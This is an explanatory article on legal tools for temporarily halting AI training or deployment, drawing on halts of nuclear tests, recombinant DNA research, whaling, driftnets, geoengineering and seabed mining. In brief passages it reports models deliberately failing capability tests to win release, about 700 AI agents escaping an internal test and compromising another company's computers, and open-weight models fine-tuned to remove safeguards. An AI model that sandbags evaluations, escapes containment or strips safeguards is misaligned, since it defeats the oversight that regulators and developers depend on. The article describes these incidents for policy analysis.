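# Legal mechanisms for temporarily halting AI training or deployment pending review

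## What a temporary halt is and what has to be shown to get one

A temporary halt is a legally backed stop to an activity that lasts only until a review, a trial or a new rule is complete. Unlike a ban, it leaves open whether the activity may continue. A halt may last days or years. Over the past half-century, courts, regulators, governments and groups of states have used them on nuclear tests, aircraft and driverless cars, and since 2023 on artificial intelligence (AI).

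Whoever decides on a temporary halt must do so with incomplete evidence of danger, because the review has not yet taken place. An immediate halt may stop something harmless, but waiting may allow damage to happen first, and a later ruling cannot repair some kinds of damage.

The evidence is also harder to get with AI. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's developer usually knows its capabilities first and most fully, but also has money and reputation at stake in keeping it running. The model itself can also make the evidence unreliable. In experiments, models have deliberately failed tests of capabilities that would have kept them from being released.

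### Four instruments

A court order binds the parties to a lawsuit. Someone who claims an injury, or the threat of one, has to bring the case and ask the judge for an interim measure, an order that protects rights or safety until the final decision. International courts call these orders provisional measures. According to the International Court of Justice's *Provisional measures* (2022), they are meant to contain the situation until the judges can consider the merits. The national counterpart is the preliminary injunction (called a temporary injunction in Florida), which forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case. The applicant has to persuade the judge before a trial has tested the evidence.

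A regulator can issue a suspension order under a statute without a prior trial, normally against a firm it supervises. The order takes effect at once, and the firm can challenge it in court afterwards. Legislatures have differed in how much of this power they give officials. In Perez's account of industrial safety law, an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to do it. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator act by its own order, for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. The European Union's Seveso Directive, on major chemical hazards, goes further and requires member states to prohibit the operation of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

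A moratorium stops a whole class of activity for everyone engaged in it. States can adopt one by agreement or resolution, and national authorities can impose one by statute or under powers that a statute gives them. Justifying a moratorium requires evidence about the class as a whole, so nobody has to show that a particular rig, laboratory or model is dangerous. This makes a moratorium quick to justify when one member of the class has just failed badly, but also open to legal challenge if that failure doesn't show that the others are dangerous. In 2010 an American judge blocked a moratorium on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that blew up.

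Governments can also use national-security powers, such as export controls. Under security law, a ministry or department can issue an executive order that names a firm or product, and the order doesn't need a president's signature. The government may never show its evidence to anyone outside the government. When the US Commerce Department used export controls against two AI models in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national-security finding.

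A firm that voluntarily withdraws its own product has not undergone a temporary halt in this sense, but such withdrawals are the most common way harmful AI gets switched off. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents from a public database of AI harms. Two language models from rival laboratories coded the incidents independently, and he judged the hard cases himself. He found a stop of some kind in 241 incidents. Private institutions made 76 of those stops by their own decision, agencies and executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms and cloud providers made 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for 32.

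### Irreparable harm and imminence

Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment or payment could not put right. Commentary in Open Casebook's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, a US legal teaching text, gives danger to life or limb as a common example, along with injuries that are nearly impossible to quantify and losses that the victim is legally barred from recovering later. Ordinary commercial loss usually does not qualify. Circuit Judge Krause (2026), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, noted that courts rarely grant injunctions before judgment, and even more rarely in contract disputes, where they can usually calculate the damage later. Her court has recognised an exception where a permanent change to a market would make the loss impossible to calculate.

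Imminence is the requirement that the harm may occur before the court can give its final decision. *Arbitral Award of Oct. 3, 1899 (Guy. v. Venez.), Provisional Measures (ICJ)* reports that the International Court of Justice, in a territorial dispute between Guyana and Venezuela, looked for a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice before its final ruling. On that wording, imminence depends as much on how soon the court will rule as on how soon the harm may occur. A harm six months away may fail the test if the trial is next month, even though a harm two years away can meet it if judgment will take three years.

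Courts add their own conditions. According to a judge of the International Court of Justice (2024), that court can order measures only if it appears at first sight to have jurisdiction, the rights the applicant asserts are plausible, the measures are linked to those rights, and the matter is urgent in the sense just given. National judges apply different conditions and also weigh what each side stands to lose.

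Applicants who want to halt an AI system can usually point to a harm that damages could not repair. If they fear that a model will help someone build a weapon, for example, people could die. It is harder to show that the risk is real and will arise before the lawsuit ends, because the model may not exist yet and the developer holds the test results.

A regulator may have to show less, because it applies whatever test its statute contains. The Seveso standard, for example, is "seriously deficient" safety measures, which can exist for years without an accident. International law also reduces what states have to show. Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage, and the duty of due diligence obliges a state to make appropriate efforts to prevent harm.

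### Six questions to ask of any halt

Perez analyses the power to stop a technology by asking what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. For a temporary halt, it is just as important to ask how it ends and what happens if the target ignores it.

1. Who may order it? A power is of little use if its holder cannot reach the activity. In a typical AI deployment the developer, the business that uses the model and the cloud company each control a part, and none of them controls the whole.

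2. What triggers it? The trigger may be an accident, a breach of a rule or a forecast of danger. Some AI laws leave the regulated firm to judge whether its own conduct has crossed the threshold.

3. Who bears the burden of proof? Whoever bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. If objectors must prove danger, a model that nobody understands stays in use; if the developer must prove safety, the same model stays off.

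4. What exactly must stop? Judges read orders narrowly. After the 2010 ruling on deepwater drilling the US government withdrew its moratorium and issued a second to the same effect, and an appeal court held that this was no contempt, because the injunction covered only the measure it named.

5. What ends it? The exit condition is the event, finding or date that ends a temporary halt. For an interim measure it is usually the judgment: a ruling in the African human rights case-law database of IHRDA describes such a measure as provisional by nature and so without effect once judgment comes. For a Clean Air Act order it is a date. Aviation regulators have tended to require a finding, namely proof that the airline has made the prescribed repair. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, none gives a complete account of when a stopped system may resume.

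6. What happens if the target disobeys? A national court can punish contempt, and a regulator can often impose a fine or take away a licence. The International Court of Justice has no enforcement power. It may report non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, a mechanism that, according to *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, it rarely uses.

### Where in a model's life a halt can take effect

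Developers begin building an AI model by collecting data such as text, images and recordings. A halt at this stage can forbid a developer to collect or use certain material. It does not affect a model already trained on that material, so American regulators have sometimes ordered firms to delete the model along with the data.

Training is the computation that produces a model's parameters, including any later fine-tuning. It runs on specialised processors and is technically simple to stop. Only a halt during training prevents a new capability from being created. This kind of halt also has the least evidence to support it, because nobody can test a model before it exists and its developer may not know what it will be able to do.

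Deployment means making a trained model available for use, and it starts inside the company that developed the model, where employees use and test it, sometimes for months, before any customer sees it. A halt that covers only public release does not stop this internal use and testing. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from an internal test and compromised the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

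Developers usually give the public access to a model by hosting it. The parameters stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests and receive answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls such models closed. The developer can withdraw a closed model from everyone by no longer answering requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer can also push a repair to every user at once.

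Even so, withdrawing a model may not immediately stop an agent that runs on it. The model only produces instructions; a separate program, often on another firm's server, carries them out. Perez counts at least six places where someone could interrupt such a system: the model's output, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the developer shuts off the output, the program may still carry out the instructions it already has. None of these interruptions would undo messages the program has already sent or payments it has already made.

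Releasing a model's weights, the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), is different in kind. Once a developer publishes them with the code needed to run them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on without needing anything further from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that existing copies cannot be rolled back wholesale and that the developer cannot make users adopt a repair. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to mark a model so that investigators can trace its descendants, but these do not allow the developer to recall copies. Built-in safeguards do not reliably survive release either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many open-weight models have been fine-tuned to disable them.

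Once a model's weights are openly released, a court can still order the developer to take down the official download page, but it cannot easily bind thousands of strangers, many of them abroad, who hold copies. A halt therefore has to come before release to contain an open-weight model. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a comparable open-weight model may be in circulation within months of a halt on a hosted one.

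### The two possible errors

A decision-maker can make a mistake by allowing something harmful or by stopping something safe. The harm from the first mistake falls largely on people who had no say in the decision, and if it is irreparable they have no remedy. Perez found no stop at all in 972 of his 1,213 AI incidents, about 80 percent, but this doesn't show that the first mistake is more common, because his database only covers harms. It would not include a safe system that a regulator stopped for no good reason, and it probably would not include a dangerous one that somebody quietly stopped in time.

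Halting a safe AI system deprives its developer of revenue and its users of whatever they relied on it for. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a halt takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. Stopping can itself do damage. A chemical plant that is shut down too abruptly may release the gas its operators were trying to contain, and hospitals, banks or utilities that depend on an AI system may have no working substitute when it is shut off. Some losses outlast the halt. After the 2010 drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

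The errors also differ in who complains. A firm that is wrongly halted knows it immediately and has lawyers. The people a model might injure next year cannot identify themselves, and neither can the patients who would have benefited from a drug a halted model would have helped find.

Whether a halt does more good than harm depends on its timing, and a halt can make matters worse even when the danger is real. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development mathematically. A one-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress lowers cumulative hazard, the running total of risk, by 0.117, which by the usual formula multiplies the chance of escaping disaster by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks as the start date moves later, and from month 15.9 a pause does net harm. By then the model already in service is dangerous, so a pause prolongs exposure to it, and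 little future risk is left for safety research to reduce. If developers move their research computing into safety work during the pause, a one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.255, but the turning point shifts only to month 16.7. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and later pauses can become better than earlier ones if stronger models make later safety research more productive.

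## 1973 to 1979: the first attempts to halt a new technology

### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia every year but one from 1966 to 1972. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, lies about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France in the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. Australia asked the court to stop all French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific until it had decided Australia's case.

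The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and France replied that it had not. France had excluded disputes about national defence from its acceptance in 1966, and it considered the 1928 treaty that Australia relied on to be defunct. It sent nobody to the hearings, and the judges went ahead without it. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), they found that the provisions Australia cited appeared at first sight to give them jurisdiction, which was enough for the Court to consider an interim order.

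Australia had to show that another test might come before the judgment. This was fairly easy because France had refused to tell Australia the dates or expected size of the tests, and had told its parliament on 2 May that the programme would go ahead as planned. The judges accepted that another explosion was an immediate possibility.

The evidence of harm was weaker. Australia argued that any radioactive material falling on its territory was potentially dangerous and that no payment could undo an injury from it. France had pointed out in a diplomatic note before the case that Australia's own radiation advisers had reported from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout did not endanger health. The Court didn't settle the disagreement, but observed that the information before it, including reports by a United Nations scientific committee, did "not exclude the possibility" that Australia might later prove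 irreparable damage from fallout. Australia therefore did not have to show that harm was likely, and the scientific doubt counted against France. Today the Court requires a real and imminent risk, which is a much higher standard.

On 22 June 1973, by eight votes to six, the International Court of Justice indicated that France should avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. Australia had asked for more, but the judges saw no need for interim protection against the pollution of the high seas or the interference with ships and aircraft that it had also complained about. France remained free to test underground, or in the atmosphere if no fallout landed on Australian territory. *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973) ended in a similar order, by the same vote, that covered New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue and the Tokelau Islands.

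France carried out another series of atmospheric tests within weeks of the order and one more in the summer of 1974. Australia told the International Court of Justice that this was "a clear and deliberate breach". The Court noted the complaint in its judgment of 20 December 1974 but made no finding on it (International Court of Justice, 1974). The order had used the word "should", and the Court did not rule until 2001 that its provisional measures are legally binding.

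The case ended because the French president and his ministers publicly announced during 1974 that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last, as France could now test underground. The Court held that a state which makes such a statement publicly, intending to be bound, takes on a legal obligation even if no other state replies. By nine votes to six, the judges found that Australia had therefore obtained what it wanted and that there was nothing left to decide. The interim measures lapsed the same day, and the Court never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues rejected the premise that Australia only wanted to end the tests, and thought its claim still had an object.

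There is little evidence that the order caused France to stop. France attributed the change to the stage its weapons programme had reached, and Judge Forster, who voted with the majority, described it "simply as a technical step forward which was due to occur". The lawsuit did, however, turn a political announcement, which a later French government could have withdrawn, into a legal commitment.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

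In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, held off on experiments with DNA from a monkey tumour virus because he could not be certain his staff were safe. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Scientists who heard of this at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

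His committee published its answer as a letter in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, including combinations of resistance not found in nature;
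- linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

For experiments with other animal DNA, the committee asked only for caution. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science would lose some worthwhile results because of the delay. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. This condition was vague, but the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

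The letter had no legal force, so the pause was not at first a temporary halt in the legal sense. The National Library of Medicine nevertheless describes it as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. This is hard to verify because the committee had set up no inspections, but there are good reasons to think compliance was high. Cohen and Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, signed the letter. Few laboratories had the materials, and others had to request them. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists requesting plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, wanted to do the same tumour-virus work that Berg had given up. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its support. The list of experiments was also short and specific, so researchers could tell what to avoid and continue with everything else.

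Some Europeans suspected the Americans of protecting their lead. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who recalled a colleague's fear of a "closed shop" in which American laboratories would go on exploring their early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Weissmann did not vouch for this claim. Berg sought wider support by inviting Europeans to help organise the international meeting.

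About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: every experiment's design should include containment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

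The NIH turned this into guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. According to the NIH (1976), the guidelines applied at once to its own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors. It expected others to adopt them but could not require it. The US government later also used its research funding to pause risky virus research.

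The Asilomar conference took place seven months after the letter, and the guidelines followed almost two years after the letter. Within a few more years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, so the pause had mostly delayed safe work. The National Library of Medicine judges that the delay was brief and that common rules and greater public confidence were worth it. European governments also paid for a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that, as Cassata and de Chadarevian recount, soon became obsolete when countries relaxed their guidelines.

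The main complaint about Asilomar is that its agenda was too narrow. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the working groups were there to identify biological hazards and gather evidence about them. *A Controversy On Tape* describes other questions that were open at the time, including whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to genetic engineering of humans. A meeting about containment could not answer these. The narrow agenda probably also helped the pause to end, since scientists who disagreed about ethics could still agree on containment measures such as airlocks.

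Firms without NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines. The NIH director issued them before his agency had completed an environmental impact statement. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he did so because he thought it most urgent to let the research proceed.

### The Cambridge moratorium

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents objected to leaving the matter to scientists and their funder. Harvard University planned a recombinant DNA laboratory there, and the city council held a crowded public hearing on the day the NIH released its guidelines. On 7 July 1976 the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only the experiments for which the NIH required P3 or P4 containment. Using the NIH's classification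 allowed the council to specify the riskier experiments precisely without needing scientific expertise.

The council also created a review board of eight citizens to advise on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could do the work safely. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this because he expected it to cause antagonism.

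The board needed longer than three months, so the council extended the moratorium by another three, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. When the board reported in January 1977, Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted 90 more days. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the council gave him 30. In February, about seven months after the moratorium began, the council adopted the board's proposals. Vellucci had tried to ban the research, but after his proposal failed he voted for the ordinance, which made the vote unanimous.

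The ordinance made the NIH guidelines local law and added to them. The Cambridge City Council (1977) required institutions to prepare a manual of all their procedures, and *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes a new five-member committee to oversee every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. Rules that had depended on federal grants now applied to anyone doing the research in Cambridge. But the city had written them for research. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council had to revive the board when companies wanted to manufacture with the technique in 1980.

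The moratorium may have been easy to obey because Harvard's laboratory was still being planned when the council voted, and the moratorium stopped experiments but allowed construction. A university with a working laboratory would have had more reason to resist.

### An article about the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors wanted officials to check its accuracy. The officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

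The government needed a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts apply a heavy presumption that such orders violate the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for national security, such as preventing the publication of troop movements in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

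In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin distinguished the Pentagon Papers case. He wrote that the papers were about past events and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. This time the government also had a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. It allowed courts to stop people from disclosing data on the design of nuclear weapons if those people had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

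Much of the argument was about whether the information was secret. Morland said he had found everything in public sources. Warren read sworn statements from scientists on both sides, decided that a panel of court experts would only add more opinions, and concluded that some of the article's concepts were not public. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid false starts. As an example of a false start, he described French physicists of the 1930s, whose mistake about the nuclear chain reaction had gone unnoticed for about a year.

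He then compared the possible errors. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the disparity of risk, and it was the deciding factor.

This reasoning wrongly puts the size of the harm ahead of its probability. For the article to lead to nuclear war, a foreign government would have had to decide to build the bomb, spend years on industrial work and then decide to use it. Warren found the harm "direct, immediate and irreparable" by treating the faster spread of weapons as the injury. If a judge may do that, almost any publication with a conceivable link to mass death could meet the test. But if a court waits until the later steps are certain, it can no longer take the information back.

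Warren was uneasy about ruling. He offered to let five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, try to settle the dispute over the deletions. When that failed, he issued the preliminary injunction in late March 1979. It bound the magazine and its staff until the final decision and covered only the secret technical material.

The magazine obeyed, but the injunction did not bind anyone else. In June its editor, Erwin Knoll, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on thermonuclear weapons, without any contact with the magazine. The court's order barred Knoll from saying whether the article was accurate. Other publications followed. The government gave up the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's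 *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and no appeal court had decided whether Warren was right.

### Why obedience and success came apart

The scientists obeyed a letter with no legal force because a biologist who broke the pause risked losing grants, materials and the respect of colleagues. France, by contrast, needed nothing from the highest international court and had already decided that testing was a matter of national defence, so it ignored the court's order.

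Obeying the injunction against *The Progressive* was not enough to keep the information secret, because people outside the order could find it too. Berg's committee avoided this problem by addressing everyone able to do the experiments. An order against a single AI developer would have the same problem if a rival could soon build a comparable model.

The recombinant DNA pause and the Cambridge moratorium each came with a body assigned to propose rules for resuming the work, and each ended when officials adopted such rules. The halts in the two court cases were meant to last until final judgment, but events intervened before either court answered the question that had justified the halt. The next applicant therefore could not rely on a ruling that atmospheric tests were unlawful or that publication of a dangerous article could lawfully be stopped.

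## From 1982: moratoria agreed between states, and the limits set by trade law

In the nuclear tests case, the International Court of Justice told only France to stop, but a moratorium agreed between states can cover every ship, company or laboratory involved. International law generally binds a state only to what it has accepted, so the force of a moratorium depends on the document that contains it. An amendment to a treaty binds the parties that do not opt out. A resolution of the United Nations General Assembly is normally only a recommendation. A decision by the conference of a treaty's parties is usually a recommendation too, unless the treaty gives it more force.

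### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission is made up of the governments that have joined a 1946 treaty. Its catch limits are in a Schedule that is legally part of the treaty. The Commission can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons. Scientists were too uncertain about the data to agree on safe catches, a problem that more research could help with. Governments also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which research could not help resolve.

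The new paragraph, 10(e), set out in the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, obliged the Commission to keep the zero limit under review and to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest. The Commission then had to consider other catch limits but did not have to adopt any. The paragraph had no expiry date.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium, according to the Commission's notes to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. The moratorium became binding on the other members on 3 February 1983. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. Norway never withdrew its objection and still hunts whales commercially. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined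 ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium.

The treaty also lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan used this exception to continue whaling in the Antarctic, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice held that Japan had broken the moratorium because the permits for its Antarctic programme were not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

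The promised scientific review took place and produced a formula for setting catches that allows for errors in counting whales. In July 1992 *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported a compromise that kept the ban until the following April but seemed to bring its end closer. The Commission endorsed the formula in 1994 but wanted an inspection scheme before it would set any catch limits, and its members never agreed on one. In 2010 they considered a draft decision (International Whaling Commission, 2010) that set out a ten-year interim period in which to settle their differences, but they could not agree on that either.

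The voting rule helps explain why the moratorium has lasted. Slightly more than a quarter of the votes could have prevented it in 1982, and the same share has since been enough to keep it in place. Many members also no longer want it to end, and in 2018 a majority adopted a declaration that treats the protection of whales as permanent.

### Driftnets

Some fishing fleets on the high seas used driftnets, which hang in the water like curtains and could be more than 48 kilometres long. Besides the fish they are meant to catch, the nets kill dolphins, turtles and seabirds. In *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989), the UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or lift it later, if the states concerned took effective conservation measures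 based on sound statistical analysis.

Two years later, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 46/215 on Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing* (1991), adopted without a vote, removed this exception. The Assembly considered that the evidence had not shown that the damage could be fully prevented, which in effect put the burden of proof on the fishing states. The resolution called on states to halve their driftnet fishing by mid-1992 and to fully implement a global moratorium by the end of that year.

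Salem Press' *Great Events from History* notes that such resolutions do not by themselves bind UN members. Even so, the UN General Assembly (1991) recorded that driftnet fishing in the South Pacific had stopped before the Assembly's deadline. In 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*, governments acknowledged substantial progress but still stressed the importance of compliance.

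American pressure is a likely reason for this success. The US government had lobbied hard for the moratorium, and in 1992 Congress passed a law that closed American ports to driftnet vessels and threatened their home countries with import bans. The fleets could also catch many of the same fish with other equipment. The moratorium has no exit condition and remains in place.

### Ocean fertilization and geoengineering

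Ocean fertilization means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008 several companies hoped to sell carbon credits for doing this. That year the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, asked governments to ensure that it did not take place until two conditions were met. The ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, quotes them:

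- there is an adequate scientific basis to justify the activity, including an assessment of its risks;
- a "global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism" is in place.

The decision exempted small-scale research in coastal waters. A government could authorise a study only if the researchers needed to gather specific data, had assessed the possible damage beforehand and worked under strict controls. They could not sell carbon credits from it. Oceanographers objected to the coastal limit because they needed to test the idea in the open ocean, where most of the water that lacks iron is.

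A German-Indian experiment in the Southern Ocean soon tested the exception. In January 2009 the German research ministry suspended the experiment while it obtained further risk assessments, then let it proceed later that month, even though the site was far from any coast. In 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Canada, which was hardly a small study of the kind the exception allowed. The Convention has no inspectors who could have stopped either project.

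In 2010 the parties extended the halt to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, including proposals to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Under the new conditions, the halt would last until there was an adequate scientific basis and appropriate consideration of the environmental, social, economic and cultural effects. The research exception no longer mentioned coastal waters but required a "controlled setting", which leaves open whether a small outdoor experiment qualifies.

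The wording gave these decisions little legal force. The 2008 text only requested action from the parties, and the 2010 text invited governments to consider a list of guidance that included the halt. In *XI/20. Climate-related geoengineering*, from 2012, the parties to the Convention invited one another to report what they had done about it. In 2024 they reaffirmed both moratoria by consensus and urged governments to implement them. The ETC Group (2024) regards this as a stronger commitment than the one made in 2010, but urging governments to act still does not legally bind them.

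In October 2013, the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted amendments that would create binding rules for marine geoengineering, as Climate Diplomacy describes in *Marine geoengineering including ocean fertilization to be regulated under amendments*. The amendments could take effect only once two-thirds of the parties had accepted them, and ten years later only a handful had. Because a global control mechanism was one of the two conditions for ending the 2008 halt, this delay also prolongs the moratorium.

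### Mining the deep seabed

Parts of the deep seabed are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Beyond national waters, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining under the control of the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. The Authority has issued contracts for exploration but has never authorised commercial mining, as the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains. Mining is on hold because the Authority's members have not finished the rules for approving it, not because the Authority has declared a moratorium.

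Under a 1994 agreement, a state can press the Authority's Council to adopt the rules by giving notice that it intends to apply for a mining contract. The Council then has two years to adopt them. After that it must consider an application even if the rules are incomplete, and states disagree about whether it must also provisionally approve the application. Nauru gave this notice in June 2021, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–28 July 2023* (2023). The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted, though the International Seabed Authority (2023) noted that no application had been submitted either. That month the Council reiterated that commercial mining should not take place without rules.

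The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that now support a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They argue mainly that scientists know too little about deep-sea life to predict the damage, some of which may be irreversible. Nauru (now Naoero) replied that a moratorium has no basis in the Convention and that precaution does not justify an indefinite prohibition. Its delegates complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". Uganda also said the rules were meant to make mining possible. The talks will continue in 2027.

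The United States is not a party to the Convention and considers itself free to license mining under its own 1980 statute. *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes how the US government revived this law. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to speed up permits, and a January 2026 rule let companies apply for exploration and mining together. The next day, The Metals Company's US subsidiary applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed.

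US officials expect to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), certification would confirm that the company has the money and technology it needs and that its plan meets the statute. The company would still need the permit, which it hopes to have by late 2027. Two conservation groups have sued over the certification of a separate exploration application. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that officials withheld documents the public needed to comment on it.

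If the United States issues a permit, the Authority's members will have to decide whether to keep waiting while an outsider mines. France and others consider such mining illegal. But the Authority cannot stop an American ship, and in July 2026 its members could not even agree to ask an international tribunal for its opinion. Meanwhile, in its own waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction, the US government has awarded its first seabed mineral leases, as Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

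The High Seas Treaty, which entered into force in January 2026, provides for emergency measures. Under Article 24, as published in Japan's official gazette (官報, 2025), the treaty's parties must adopt such measures, if necessary, when a natural event or "human-caused disaster" has caused, or will probably cause, serious or irreversible harm to marine life beyond national waters. The measures are meant to keep the harm from getting worse. The parties must reconsider each measure at their next meeting, and it expires after two years at the latest.

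This power would be hard to use against planned mining, because supporters of a halt would have to argue that a mine operating as intended is a disaster, and that neither the Seabed Authority nor the rest of the treaty could deal with the harm in time. The United States has not ratified this treaty either.

### Why states obey moratoria, and why moratoria last

Whether a moratorium is legally binding is a poor guide to whether states comply. The driftnet resolution was only a recommendation, yet it largely ended driftnet fishing on the high seas. Fleets that continued faced the loss of ports and markets. The whaling moratorium was binding except on governments that objected to it, and Norway and Japan were willing to accept diplomatic damage to keep whaling. Seabed mining is harder to assess because nobody had a working commercial mine to close. The members have given up little by holding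 back so far, and the American applications are the first serious test of their restraint.

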